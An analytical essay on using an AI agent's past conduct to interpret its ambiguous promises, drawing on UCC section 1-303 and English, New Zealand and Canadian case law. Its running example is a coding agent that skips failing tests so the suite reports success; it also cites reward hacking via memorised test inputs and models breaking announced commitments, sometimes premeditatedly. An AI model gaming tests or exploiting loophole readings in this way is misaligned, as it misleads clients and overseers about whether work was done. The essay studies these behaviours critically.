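# Using an AI agent's past conduct to interpret what it promised

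## The two contract doctrines and how they would apply to an AI agent

When two parties disagree about what their contract means, an American court may look at how they have behaved. Their conduct in earlier contracts with each other, called a course of dealing, may show what they usually meant by a phrase. Their conduct while carrying out the disputed contract is called a course of performance. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* explains that the parties know best what they meant by their words, and that what they did under the agreement is the best indication of that meaning.

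AI agents now make promises as well. An office assistant promises to send a report once an export finishes, or a coding agent promises to repair a program, and the wording is often ambiguous. A judge (here, the human or AI system that decides whether the agent kept its promise) then has to choose a meaning, and the agent's past conduct is an obvious thing to consult. But the agent may already have found a shortcut that satisfies the words without doing what the other side wanted. A judge who reads the promise in light of that history may accept the shortcut as what the promise meant.

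### A promise that outlives its episode

Suppose a software firm runs a coding agent for a client. At the end of one session, the agent writes that it will "hand over the repository with all tests passing" in the next. A repository is a program's collection of files, and the tests are short programs that check whether the code works correctly. The broad reading of the promise is that the code must work, while the narrow reading is that the test command must report no failures, even if the agent got that result by marking the failing tests to be skipped. The agent skipped tests after making similar promises in earlier sessions.

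Computer scientists call such a promise a commitment. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) write it as (A, y, φ, α), meaning that the agent A owes the creditor y the action α once the condition φ holds. The creditor is the counterparty, in this case the client, and the condition is the end of the next session. Nobody disputes that the session has ended, so the disagreement is only about α, the action the agent promised.

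Each session is an episode, one bounded run of the agent that ends with a score. Many episodes can come from a single policy version, which is a fixed state of the agent's weights, instructions, tools and memory. Tools and memory are included because they determine whether a promise can reach a later episode. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests like "remind me tomorrow". With no tools and no information about when they would run again, four open-weight models promised the impossible or claimed to have done it already in 45.9% of responses. A frontier model did so in 4.4%, mostly because it declined or asked a question instead. The coding agent's promise can affect the next session only if a stored note carries it there or the client repeats it.

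Even an agent that can read its old promise may have no reason to honour it. Developers train a learned agent by adjusting it towards whatever raised its score within an episode. If it makes a promise in one episode that is due in the next, any credit for sounding helpful comes in the first episode and the work falls in the second. Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* discusses a simple case with this structure. Each day an agent either takes 1 point for itself or gives 10 points to the next day's agent, and each day counts as an episode. Agents that always give would score far more over time. But an agent that begins the day with nothing scores 1 by taking and 0 by giving, and an agent that begins with a gift of 10 scores 11 by taking and 10 by giving, so taking always scores one point more that day. When Krueger and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2020, simple agents trained with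 a basic policy-gradient method, which makes high-scoring actions more likely, learned to take.

The result depends on the training method. Carlsmith reports that the same experiments included a form of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, and with some settings those agents gave almost 90% of the time. Selection among whole populations of agents also favoured giving. So training may exert pressure over a longer span than the unit a developer calls an episode. An agent can also care about what happens beyond that span. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* gives tentative odds for near-future AI systems that pursue reward for its own sake: 55% that they care only about the current episode, and 45% that they also care about later ones. An agent that cares about later episodes might keep a promise for their sake, but it might also protect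 a convenient reading of the promise for the same reason.

The judge changes these incentives if the second episode's score depends on whether the agent kept its promise. The agent is then rewarded within that episode for keeping it, but gets no extra reward for doing more than the minimum the judge will accept. The choice of reading therefore settles the complaint about last night's work and also determines what further training will reward.

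### Section 1-303

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that American states enact, with small variations, as their own commercial law. Its section 1-303 contains both doctrines. New York's version, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), defines a course of performance as a pattern in how the two sides behave under one deal. The pattern counts only if certain conditions are met.

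A course of performance requires an agreement that involves repeated occasions for performance by a party, so a promise to hand over one repository once cannot give rise to one. A single occasion does not qualify, according to the comment that the Hawaii State Legislature publishes. Two may be enough, as in a dispute described in the case notes beneath the comment, where a seller had twice kept its old price for a buyer after a general increase. The court accepted that a jury could treat those two occasions as showing what the seller understood the contract to mean.

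The other party must also have known the nature of the performance and had an opportunity to object. Here, the client must have known that the agent skipped tests, not just that a repository arrived. With that knowledge and opportunity, the client must then have accepted the performance or acquiesced in it by not objecting. If any of these elements is missing, the conduct is not a course of performance, though it may still be useful evidence of how the agent behaves.

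The definition of a course of dealing is looser. It covers a sequence of conduct in previous transactions between the same parties, if the sequence can fairly be regarded as "establishing a common basis of understanding" for interpreting what they say and do. One incident is again not enough, according to a federal decision cited in an annotation to Wisconsin's version of the section on the legal site Justia. The definition doesn't separately require knowledge and an opportunity to object. But the word "common" largely implies both, because two parties can hardly share an understanding through conduct that one of them never saw.

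Conduct before an agreement can be a course of dealing, and conduct after or under it can be a course of performance, as the official comment in the DC Code's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade* (2019) explains. For an AI agent, which doctrine applies depends on how its promises divide up the work. Suppose the coding agent promises on Monday to hand over the repository, with all tests passing, at the end of each of the next six nightly runs, and the client complains on the fourth night. The first three nights fall under the disputed promise, so they are a course of performance. If the agent instead makes a new promise every evening and completes the work by morning, the same three nights, with the same skipped tests, belong to earlier transactions and are a course of dealing. Agents mostly take work one task at a time, so course of dealing will probably apply more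 often.

The classification matters because section 1-303 also ranks the sources of meaning. The judge must first try to read everything together, construing the express terms and the conduct as consistent with each other whenever that is reasonable. Only when it is unreasonable does the order of priority apply:

1. the express terms of the agreement
2. course of performance
3. course of dealing
4. usage of trade

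A usage of trade is a practice so regular in a place or line of business that people in it can expect others to follow it. For the coding agent, this would be how software developers generally use the phrase "all tests passing". Conduct that meets these requirements can give a specific term a particular meaning, and it can supplement or qualify the agreement. A course of performance that contradicts a term may also help to show a waiver (the client gave up the right to insist on the term) or a modification (the two sides changed the term).

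It is doubtful whether the Code would govern the client's contract, because its article on sales covers goods and writing software to order looks more like a service. But the approach is much the same outside the Code. Open Casebook's *Parol evidence rule* reprints a comment from the Restatement of Contracts, an influential summary of general American contract law, under which a course of dealing may explain or supplement even a written agreement that the parties meant to be final. UC Berkeley's *Contract Interpretation* lists the same four sources for interpreting ambiguous terms and notes that courts typically rank them in the Code's order.

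### Why the priority of express terms does not exclude the loophole

Express terms outrank past conduct only where the two conflict. A loophole creates no such conflict, because it is a reading that the words permit, even though it defeats what the counterparty evidently wanted. If the agent promised that all tests would pass but some never ran, its history of skipping tests could therefore support a loophole reading despite the ranking.

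The documentation of pytest, a widely used program for running Python tests, offers support for both the agent's and the client's reading of the promise. When pytest finishes, it returns a number to the program that started it. *Exit codes* defines 0 as "All tests were collected and passed successfully" and 1 as meaning that some tests failed. There is no number for skipped tests, so a run in which the agent has skipped every failing test returns 0, and the description of 0 nearly repeats the agent's promise. But the same documentation says that a skipped test produces a "skip result", and pytest counts skipped tests separately, although it hides the details by default. A client who reads the summary line can therefore fairly answer that a skipped test did not pass. Since neither reading is absurd, a judge would turn to past conduct to decide between them.

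By contrast, if the agent hands over the repository with three failures showing in the report, it contradicts the promise on both readings. However many times the agent had done this before, the express terms would prevail over its past conduct in determining what the promise meant, and the client's silence could matter only to waiver or modification. Ranking express terms first therefore settles the question of meaning for a crude breach like this one, but a cleverer breach that fits one of the readings still has to be examined at the next stage.

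The two readings also differ widely in practice. *Reward hacking* usually means scoring well by a route that defeats the purpose of the task, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists adding skips among the ways a coding agent can tamper with the tests used to judge its work. An agent can also satisfy the test command without skipping anything. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) set coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked features individually, while a hidden set checked the same features in combination, as a user would use them, and added no new requirements. Every frontier agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests. On the hidden tests, the agent Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower, and the worst gaps grew with the size of the program.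 One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, yet on the narrow reading that agent kept its promise. The broad reading therefore requires more than a ban on skipping, and a client who wants working code has to rely on something beyond the test report.

### The legal party and the promisor

A court would not treat the coding agent as a party to a contract. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, a contract can arise from the interaction of "electronic agents of the parties" even if no individual knew what those agents were doing, but the parties are the people or companies behind the software. Similarly, under the federal electronic signatures clause quoted in TinyFish's *The Load-Bearing Word*, a machine's action counts only if it is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, explains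 that the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, defines its subject as a relation between one person and another. Kolt uses that law to identify problems with AI agents, such as how much discretion they have. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues for more caution in applying it directly, because AI agents are "fundamentally software", and instead treats it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet.

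In the running example, the legal promisor is the deployer, the firm that put the agent to work, so the firm pays if the client sues. For scoring, the promisor is the agent, because the judge's ruling affects the agent's score and, through training, its later behaviour. There can be a promisor for scoring even when there is no legal promisor. For example, a firm that runs the agent on its own code has no contract with anyone, but it still needs to know whether the agent did what it undertook to do.

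Treating the agent as the promisor uses contract law's method of interpretation without its legal authority, and the reason for the method also applies less well to an agent. Hoffman observes in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* that legal interpretation seeks the thoughts of a mind. A merchant's past conduct is some evidence of what the merchant understood the words to mean, but a trained agent's past conduct may show only which behavior scored well in training.

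### The nearest experiments

No published system or experiment appears to apply these two doctrines to agents' promises across episodes. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) had already proposed borrowing from legal interpretation to convey human goals to AI systems. A procedure for judges has to combine contract law with experiments that each cover part of the problem.

Wei and colleagues have done the closest work on promises. In 1,440 scripted episodes, an assistant promises to do something for one member of a team, and in most of them somebody later tries to cancel the promise. One small model still carried out the promise in 69% of runs after the person it was owed to had directly cancelled it. A larger model from the same family dropped the promise in 89% of runs when a colleague who had no right to cancel it tried to do so. Both models failed to track whether a promise still stood, within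 a single episode and with promises whose meaning was clear.

Others have studied whether models keep their word when they would gain by breaking it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in one-shot economic games and found that they departed from their announced move in 56.6% of scenarios. The researchers had assigned the announcements themselves and attached no penalty to breaking them, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an agent would break promises that it makes on its own and that somebody scores. *When Agents Lie* (2026) extends the work to repeated games in which the models make their own promises.

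Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest of the text. Lay readers succeeded about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and language models 88% of the time, which is encouraging for the use of AI judges. But the models' accuracy was only around 60% where the parties had chosen an unusual term. Evidence of a course of dealing is meant to reveal unusual private understandings, and the models in this experiment saw only the contract, not how the parties had treated each other before.

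## Deciding whether to look at past conduct at all

If the words of the coding agent's promise and the situation in which the agent made it leave only one sensible meaning, a judge can rule without asking what happened on earlier nights. The first step is therefore to list the meanings the words could reasonably have.

The coding agent's promise has at least three possible readings. The narrow one requires only that no failures be reported, and the broad one requires working code. A middle reading requires every test in the repository to run and pass, which forbids skipping tests but allows a program that does nothing except satisfy them. The judge then asks which of these readings remain reasonable given the whole exchange between the agent and the client.

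Legal systems differ over whether a judge may consider the parties' conduct when interpreting a contract. Most of the debate is about conduct after signing, but the reasons on each side are also relevant to earlier conduct.

### The English bar and New Zealand's reply

English courts do not interpret a written contract by what the parties did after making it. The leading case is *Whitworth Street Estates (Manchester) Ltd v James Miller and Partners Ltd* (1970), about a building contract that did not state which country's law governed it. One side argued that the parties' later behaviour showed they had intended English law from the start. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, refused to consider that behaviour for this purpose. Lord Reid reasoned that a contract could otherwise mean one thing on the day it was signed and another a month or a year later because of what had happened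 since.

The question arose again in *L. Schuler A.G. v. Wickman Machine Tool Sales Ltd* (1973). A sales firm's contract made it a "condition" that the firm visit named motor manufacturers every week, and the parties disputed whether a single breach let the other side end the contract. The House of Lords kept to its rule, and Lord Wilberforce called reliance on later conduct "nothing but the refuge of the desperate".

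The bar is narrower than it sounds. Later conduct can still show that the parties made a new contract or changed the old one. It can also support an estoppel, which stops someone from going back on a position that another person has relied on. English courts can also consider earlier conduct, because they read a contract against the background facts that both sides knew when making it, such as a previous transaction between them.

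So the English rule would give the coding agent's client little protection. If the agent makes a new promise every evening, the tests it skipped on earlier nights come before the latest promise, and an English judge could consider them. The rule would exclude them only if the agent made one promise for the whole week, before it started skipping tests. But the timing of the promise doesn't change how reliable the skipped tests are as evidence.

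The fullest reply to Lord Reid came in the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Wholesale Distributors Limited v Gibbons Holdings Limited* (2007). A company had taken over a warehouse sublease and promised to pay rent "during the remainder of the term of the lease". The sublease ended in 2002 but obliged the tenant to take a new one until 2010, and the parties disagreed about whether the promise ran to 2002 or 2010. Justice Tipping thought that Lord Reid had confused evidence of a meaning with a change of meaning: "Evidence of subsequent conduct does not invite a subsequent meaning." In his view, such evidence helps a court find out what the words meant on the day of signing, and courts should not give up useful evidence without a strong reason.

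Tipping would consider later conduct only if it involved both parties, actively or passively. This excluded the tenant's internal papers, even though they suggested that its staff believed the company was bound until 2010. Tipping did admit evidence that the tenant had sublet part of the warehouse for a period that could run past 2002, but this proved nothing, because a tenant with only an option to stay until 2010 could have done the same. All five judges decided that the tenant was bound until 2010, and Tipping found that the later conduct did not affect the answer. Three of the other judges were willing to use later conduct in a suitable case, while Justice Blanchard left the point open.

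New Zealand's highest court settled the matter in 2021, in a dispute over the sale of coal mining rights. According to Shortland Chambers' *Supreme Court settles law on contract interpretation* (2021), the judges agreed on the principles but split over what the contract meant. LawFuel's *New Zealand Supreme Court Reviews Principles of Contract Interpretation* explains that the Evidence Act allows relevant evidence unless there is a reason to exclude it, such as unfair prejudice.

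Tipping's argument is persuasive for a company that knew what it meant when it signed, but weaker for an agent whose developer retrains it halfway through the week. The agent's conduct on the remaining nights then shows how a different policy version behaves, which is poor evidence of what the earlier version's promise meant. A judge who relied on that conduct would be letting later events change the promise's meaning, as Lord Reid feared.

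### Canada's condition and its three dangers

Canadian courts take a middle course, admitting later conduct only if the contract is still ambiguous after the judge has considered its text and the facts both sides knew when they made it. The Ontario Court of Appeal explained why in *Shewchuk v. Blackmont Capital Inc.* (2016), which is reprinted in Blaney McMurtry's *Responding Book of Authorities of the Applicants* (2018). British Columbia's Court of Appeal has since applied the same condition, as the law firm McCarthy Tétrault notes in its summary of *Wade v. Duck* (2018).

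Shewchuk was a stockbroker in the retail arm of an investment firm. The firm's standard pay plan gave brokers a discretionary fee, which could be zero, for referring business to its capital markets arm. Shewchuk negotiated a side agreement for an extra 10% on "all transactions" he brought in, and later claimed that this included four capital markets deals. "All transactions" seemed to cover them. But the agreement promised 10% "over and above" what was payable under the plan, which is odd wording if the plan might pay nothing. It also left the rest of the plan in force and barred Shewchuk from telling the capital markets arm about it.

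The court therefore found the agreement ambiguous and looked at what Shewchuk did next. For months Shewchuk, a broker, had tried to negotiate a share of capital markets revenue without mentioning the side agreement, sometimes on worse terms than it would have given. Someone who believed the matter was already settled would hardly have behaved like that, and Shewchuk lost the case.

Although the evidence was useful here, the court named three dangers in relying on later conduct. All three also arise with an agent's conduct, both before and after it makes a promise.

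The parties' behaviour may change over time, and any interpretation based on it changes with it. A developer's update can change an AI agent's behaviour overnight.

Conduct may also be ambiguous, and Blakes' *Acting The Part* (2016) observes that ambiguous conduct is of little use in resolving an ambiguity. The coding agent might have skipped a test because it treated skipping as compatible with "passing", but it might equally have run out of time or lacked the network connection the test needed.

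The last danger is that a party may deliberately act in a way that supports the reading it prefers. An agent can do this unintentionally. If skipping tests raised its score, training made it skip tests more often, and its record came to favour the reading under which it scores well. Shewchuk's conduct was convincing partly because it went against the broker's own claim. The coding agent's conduct supports the reading that requires the least work from the agent, so a judge has much less reason to trust that conduct as evidence.

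### Rules with no such condition

American law is more open to evidence of past conduct. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a court can consider a course of dealing or a course of performance without first finding the language ambiguous. The official comment to section 2-202, which deals with final written agreements for the sale of goods, expressly rejects that requirement. This fits section 1-303, under which the judge reads words and conduct together from the start.

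Two international instruments are at least as open to evidence of past conduct, and neither requires the contract to be ambiguous first. Article 8 of the United Nations convention on international sales of goods requires a court to give due consideration to all relevant circumstances, including the practices the parties have established between themselves and their subsequent conduct. Article 4.3 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, contains a similar list.

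These rules suit merchants, who often give words private meanings. If two firms have always counted a "dozen" as thirteen, a judge who considers only the word, because it seems clear, will get their contract wrong. Under the Canadian condition, courts accept some risk of that error to protect against unreliable conduct.

The protection matters more for a learned agent, because training can produce a long and consistent record that reflects no shared understanding. There is a good case for applying the Canadian order to everything the agent has done, including its dealings before the promise. That would be stricter than the rule in any of the legal systems described here, since even English courts admit earlier dealings as background. Whether that strictness is acceptable depends on how often a judge can find the right meaning without the history.

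### How much the text can settle

The best measurement so far comes from an experiment in which Arbel and Hoffman hid a contract term from their readers. The main study used three agreements from American court files: a rapper's booking contract, an injured worker's fee agreement with a law firm, and a tea company's contract for bottles. For each, the researchers described a dispute that the hidden clause would have decided and offered four possible outcomes, so a guess would be right a quarter of the time.

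The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, each run 20 times. The models did far better than people overall, but scores varied greatly by contract. Members of the public were right 71% of the time about the lawyers' fee but only 32% about the rapper's booking, where most models scored above 90%. On the bottle contract, the models did no better than the public. Even when the models correctly answered that the tea company had to pay for surplus bottles, they never gave the right price in the follow-up question. They nearly always chose a price that appeared prominently elsewhere in the contract.

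Much of the models' success came from knowing what such contracts usually contain. The models still scored 68% when they were given only a contract's title and the dispute, compared with 88% when they could read the contract. Their score fell to 60% when the researchers rewrote the contracts to favour the opposite side.

A second study, of 119 mostly recent commercial contracts, found the same tendency to assume the usual term. The models scored 87% overall. Their accuracy was about 94% when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule and around 60% when it didn't, although a model sorted the clauses into those two groups. All six models got the same five contracts wrong, all of them unconventional, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. Several AI judges may therefore agree on a reading simply because they share an expectation.

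The results apply only partly to promises written by agents. The contracts were long, and readers could use a price or a termination clause to infer the missing term, whereas an agent's promise may be a single sentence in a chat. The models had also learned from a vast number of ordinary contracts, and no comparable collection of settled agent promises exists. Finally, readers had to supply a missing clause, while the coding agent's judge has to choose between meanings of words that are already there.

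A more important difference is that the experiment had a correct answer, because the parties had signed the clause before the researchers hid it. Arbel and Hoffman accept that one can learn little from their method about cases where the parties disagreed or would have disagreed. The client and the coding agent may never have shared a view about skipped tests, and if they didn't, there is no hidden agreement for a judge to recover, however good the judge is at prediction.

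A judge who works only from the text will do best when a promise has its usual meaning. Most clients who ask for passing tests want code that works, so this judge would probably reject the argument that the agent could keep its promise by skipping tests. The judge would do worst when the two sides had an unusual understanding, for instance that the agent could always skip three tests for a feature the client had retired. A complete ban on evidence of past conduct would do the most harm in those cases, so it makes more sense to delay looking at that evidence than to exclude it permanently.

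### Making the first reading without the history

The judge in the coding case should begin with the promise, the client's request and the state of the repository at the time. Canadian courts limit the background to facts that both sides knew or reasonably ought to have known, and that limit is useful here. If the deployer's private instructions to the agent define success as a test command that reports no failures, they cannot help show what the promise meant between the two sides, because the client never saw them. The agent's private reasoning falls outside the background for the same reason, much like the tenant's internal papers in the New Zealand case.

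Often this material will be enough. If the client had written "this version goes to customers on Friday", both sides would have known that people were about to use the program. A report of no failures would be no use for that purpose if the agent got it by switching off the tests that failed. This rules out the narrow reading, even though the agent has skipped tests before.

Suppose instead that the client had written "get the build green by morning". Programmers call a build green when the automatic checks report no failures, and those checks usually accept skipped tests. The narrow reading is therefore reasonable, although the client can still argue that nobody calls a build green to hide broken code. Since more than one reading remains, the judge has a reason to look at the agent's past conduct.

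Before looking at past conduct, the judge should write down the possible readings of the promise, which one they prefer, how confident they are and why. Judgements about whether a text is ambiguous are easily swayed. Arbel and Hoffman cite a 2010 experiment by Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, who asked people whether the wording of statutes was ambiguous and found that their policy preferences strongly biased their answers. A history of past conduct could have a similar effect. A judge who has just read a record of twenty nights of skipped tests may find the narrow reading reasonable because it has become familiar, declare the promise ambiguous, and then admit the history to resolve an ambiguity that the history created.

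Human judges find it hard to keep past conduct from influencing how they read a promise, because they usually hear all the evidence in one trial. With an AI judge, one run can receive the promise and its background and record a reading, and a fresh run can then receive that record together with the history. The record should also include the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, as Arbel and Hoffman would require of anyone who relies on a model's prediction in court. If the judge's answers vary from run to run, several first readings are better than one.

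No published experiment appears to have tested whether this precaution changes rulings on agents' promises. The 2010 study concerned statutes and political preferences, so it supports the idea only indirectly. But the precaution takes little effort and gives a reviewer something to check. If the judge preferred the broad reading at first and the narrow one after seeing the history, the history probably caused the change. The reviewer can then ask whether the history contained any sign of a shared understanding or only repeated skipping.

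Judges should make an exception for private meanings, because a promise can look clear to an outsider and still have meant something else to both sides. In the New Zealand case, Justice Anderson thought courts should follow such a meaning, even against ordinary usage, where the conduct of both parties reveals it. A judge who finds the promise clear should therefore still look at the history if someone can point to such conduct. The agent's own habit of skipping tests would not qualify. But if the client's engineers had regularly marked tests to be skipped and then told the agent that "all tests pass", the judge would have good reason to look.

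## Deciding which earlier episodes count

When a judge looks at past conduct, the deployer can usually supply a lot of it. The coding agent may have run every night for a year, for several clients and on three versions of the model, and promised passing tests on most nights. Only some of these episodes help show what the latest promise meant. An episode counts only if it involves the same parties and a similar promise made in a similar setting, and there must be more than one such episode.

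### Who counts as the same party

The requirement that the parties be the same is fairly easy to apply on the client's side. If the agent skipped tests for another firm, that may show a habit, but this client had no part in it.

Identifying who made the promise is harder, because the party could be the deployer, the model's weights, the policy version, or the agent together with its memory. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) helps by distinguishing two kinds of identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI system to a responsible human or company. Thick identity separates AI agents from one another, as lasting units with coherent goals of their own.

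On a thin view of identity, the past conduct that counts is the deployer's, since the deployer is the legal promisor and stays the same through every update to the agent. But the deployer may also run a billing chatbot for the same client, and a judge can learn little about what the coding agent means by "passing" from how the chatbot uses "done".

One option is to count every episode produced by the same weights, since copies with the same weights tend to behave alike. But this is too broad, because thousands of deployers may run those weights under different instructions. Arbel and colleagues doubt that weights are the right unit, because whatever has the goals may also include shared memory, context or a group of subagents. Their example is Anthropic's commitment to preserve its models' weights, made partly because some models try to avoid shutdown. That commitment will not reassure an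 agent whose goals belong to a single conversation.

A policy version's own episodes are the best guide to its behaviour. But if every change in memory creates a new version, there are almost no earlier episodes to compare. An agent that writes itself a note each night would start the next night as a different version. It could never build up a course of dealing, even though it remembers its dealings better than an agent that takes no notes.

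The remaining candidate is the agent together with its memory. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, which has no memory of its own between sessions. Separate software retrieves earlier sessions and inserts a document called the Card, which sets out Ada's identity and eleven values. If Ada made promises to a client, the history of their dealings would be stored outside the model. Most clients would probably think of Ada as the same business partner from month to month. But the design works with any model, so a developer could replace Claude Sonnet, and the new model might act differently on the same remembered promise.

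Arbel and colleagues would use goals to decide what counts as one agent. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as one, or they will arrange for the blame to fall where it does them the least harm.

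This test makes sense for penalties and for scoring an agent, because a penalty has to apply to whatever produced the conduct. It works less well for interpretation, because two agents with the same goal can use words differently. In the repeated games of *When Agents Lie*, every model had the same instruction to maximise its own payoff, yet the models seemed to differ in whether they treated an announcement as a commitment.

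A workable compromise is to treat the deployer as the party and leave out any episode in which the agent's setup differed in a way that could affect the disputed words. An episode would still count if the only difference was a note about the client's holidays, but not if the instructions about what to do with failing tests had changed.

Arbel and colleagues propose a more ambitious solution, the "algorithmic corporation", a legal entity owned by identifiable people and run by AI systems that could act only with a digital certificate. Like an ordinary company, it would remain the same party when its models were replaced, and the certificates would give a judge a reliable list of its past acts. The judge would still have to ask whether the corporation's current model uses words as the previous one did.

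### After retraining, new instructions or lost memory

Companies also lose track of what they did in the past, as the Ninth Circuit's *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981) illustrates. Shell, the seller mentioned earlier, had twice kept its old price, in 1970 and 1971, for Nanakuli, a paving contractor in Hawaii that bought asphalt under a 1969 contract. By 1974 the Shell officials who had negotiated the contract were gone. Their successors had never seen the contract, and the files they searched held nothing from before 1972. They didn't ask Shell's own representative in Hawaii, who had been there since 1964, and they refused to hold the price again. The federal appeals court still allowed the jury to use the earlier conduct against Shell.

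Retraining an agent doesn't erase what the client learned from earlier episodes, and a client who hasn't heard about the change can reasonably expect the same words to mean the same thing. So the older episodes remain evidence of what the client expected, even if they are poor evidence of how the new version uses the words.

There is no general theory of how much an agent can change before its earlier episodes stop counting. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time until none of the originals is left. An agent can likewise receive new weights, then a modified prompt, then new context. Arbel and colleagues accept that continuity of goals and beliefs doesn't settle when it becomes a different agent. A judge may find an experiment more useful than a theory. The deployer can give the old and new versions the same promises and the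 same failing tests. If the two act alike, the judge can still count the older episodes.

A change of instructions is easier to miss. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated Paul, a personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. After a series of automatic status checks, Paul began to refer to "Paul" as somebody else. This happened because the software supplied the instructions describing Paul when a session began but left them out whenever the session resumed. The agent could still read everything it had said as Paul, since the conversation history was intact.

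Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. It occurred in none of the 20 sessions that had the instructions on every turn, but in 37 of the 40 that lacked them on resumed turns. Putting the instructions back restored the Paul persona. The persona also persisted in all 20 sessions where a rich conversation with a human came just before the instructions disappeared.

A transcript may look like the continuous work of one agent when it isn't. Some agents that had lost their instructions went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them, but when asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept their instructions. A judge therefore needs a log of the instructions that the software supplied on each turn. The experiments used one model and measured identity, so they don't show whether an agent in this state would also treat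 Paul's promises as somebody else's.

If the coding agent had no record of earlier nights and still skipped tests each time, the repetition came from its training and instructions, not from an understanding it had built up with this client. An agent that still had its notes might have such an understanding, but the notes could also have led it to copy its earlier shortcut.

### Similar promises in similar settings

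Even when the party is plainly the same, its conduct under one promise may be weak evidence about another. The best evidence comes from *When Agents Lie*, which tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in six economic games. Groups of five agents played each game for ten rounds, and the researchers ran every combination of game and group 20 times.

In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, announced in turn what they would do, and then chose an action after seeing all the announcements. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated each other's trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and those ratings fed into the next round's planning. An agent broke its announcement if it did something else. The researchers called the break premeditated if the agent's private plan had already differed from its announcement.

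In groups made up of a single model, the same model could be almost perfectly honest in one game and almost never honest in another:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 10% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

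The payoffs explain part of this. In Weakest Link, the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward, so an agent gains nothing by promising high effort and then slacking. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish whatever the others order, but if all five order it, each gets 2 points instead of the 3 they would get if all ordered the cheap one. Payoffs can't explain everything, though, because Llama still broke a quarter of its announcements in Weakest Link.

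Agents that broke their word had often planned to. In the settings with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaks were premeditated, though only 4.5% were for GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma. A written plan may not reflect what actually drives the model, however.

A judge should compare what the agent stood to gain in the earlier episode and the current one, as well as the wording of its promises. Suppose a coding agent promised passing tests on thirty nights when the tests already passed. Those nights show nothing about what it means by "passing tests" when a test fails an hour before the deadline. The judge should also compare the purpose of the work, because a client who wants a rough demonstration may not mind skipped tests, but one who is about to release the program to customers will.

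The two sides may disagree about how far an announcement binds. When the researchers put one Llama agent among four Claude agents in the Diner's Dilemma, with Llama announcing first, Llama averaged 0.02 points a round and the Claude agents 2.62. Among four GPT agents, Llama averaged 0.82 and the GPT agents 2.37. *When Agents Lie* attributes the gap to Llama treating announcements as commitments to coordinate around, while the other models treated them as cheap talk, which binds nobody and has no direct effect on payoffs. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

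The payoff gap is clear, but this explanation for it is less certain. In the group with four Claude agents, the Claude agents' actions matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time, while Llama's actions matched the Claude agents' announcements only 55% of the time. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned more than the others. Still, a course of dealing has to show a common understanding, and ten rounds between the same agents didn't reliably produce one.

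The timing of an episode also matters, because an agent's conduct can change during a game. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% of its announcements in every round, while Claude broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second, and between 12% and 28% for most of the game. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, where everyone loses unless someone makes a sacrifice, the share of announcements GPT-5.2 broke rose from 10% to 33%. A deployer who chose which rounds of the Diner's Dilemma to show could make Claude look either reliable or unreliable. The judge should therefore ask for the whole sequence and give more weight to the episodes closest to the disputed promise.

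Sometimes agents' announcements changed to match their conduct. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played the Diner's Dilemma together, they began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they were announcing the expensive dish and ordering it. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4, although they weren't ordering the cheap dish any more often.

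Groups of Llama agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, breaking 98.4% of their announcements over the ten rounds. This hurt no one, since each agent earned 2.99 points a round, almost the most that the group could share equally. Anyone who had watched a few rounds could have predicted the cheap dish from the word "expensive". A judge who looked only for regularity might conclude that "expensive" had come to mean "cheap" within this group.

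The agents' ratings of one another count against that conclusion. Their average trust was 1.07 out of 5, where 1 meant that the other player would definitely defect or lie, and it never recovered. They seem to have regarded one another as liars, which makes a shared code unlikely. A consistent departure from what was promised becomes a convention only if both sides come to rely on it. For example, a client may be able to predict that the agent will skip tests without having agreed to it.

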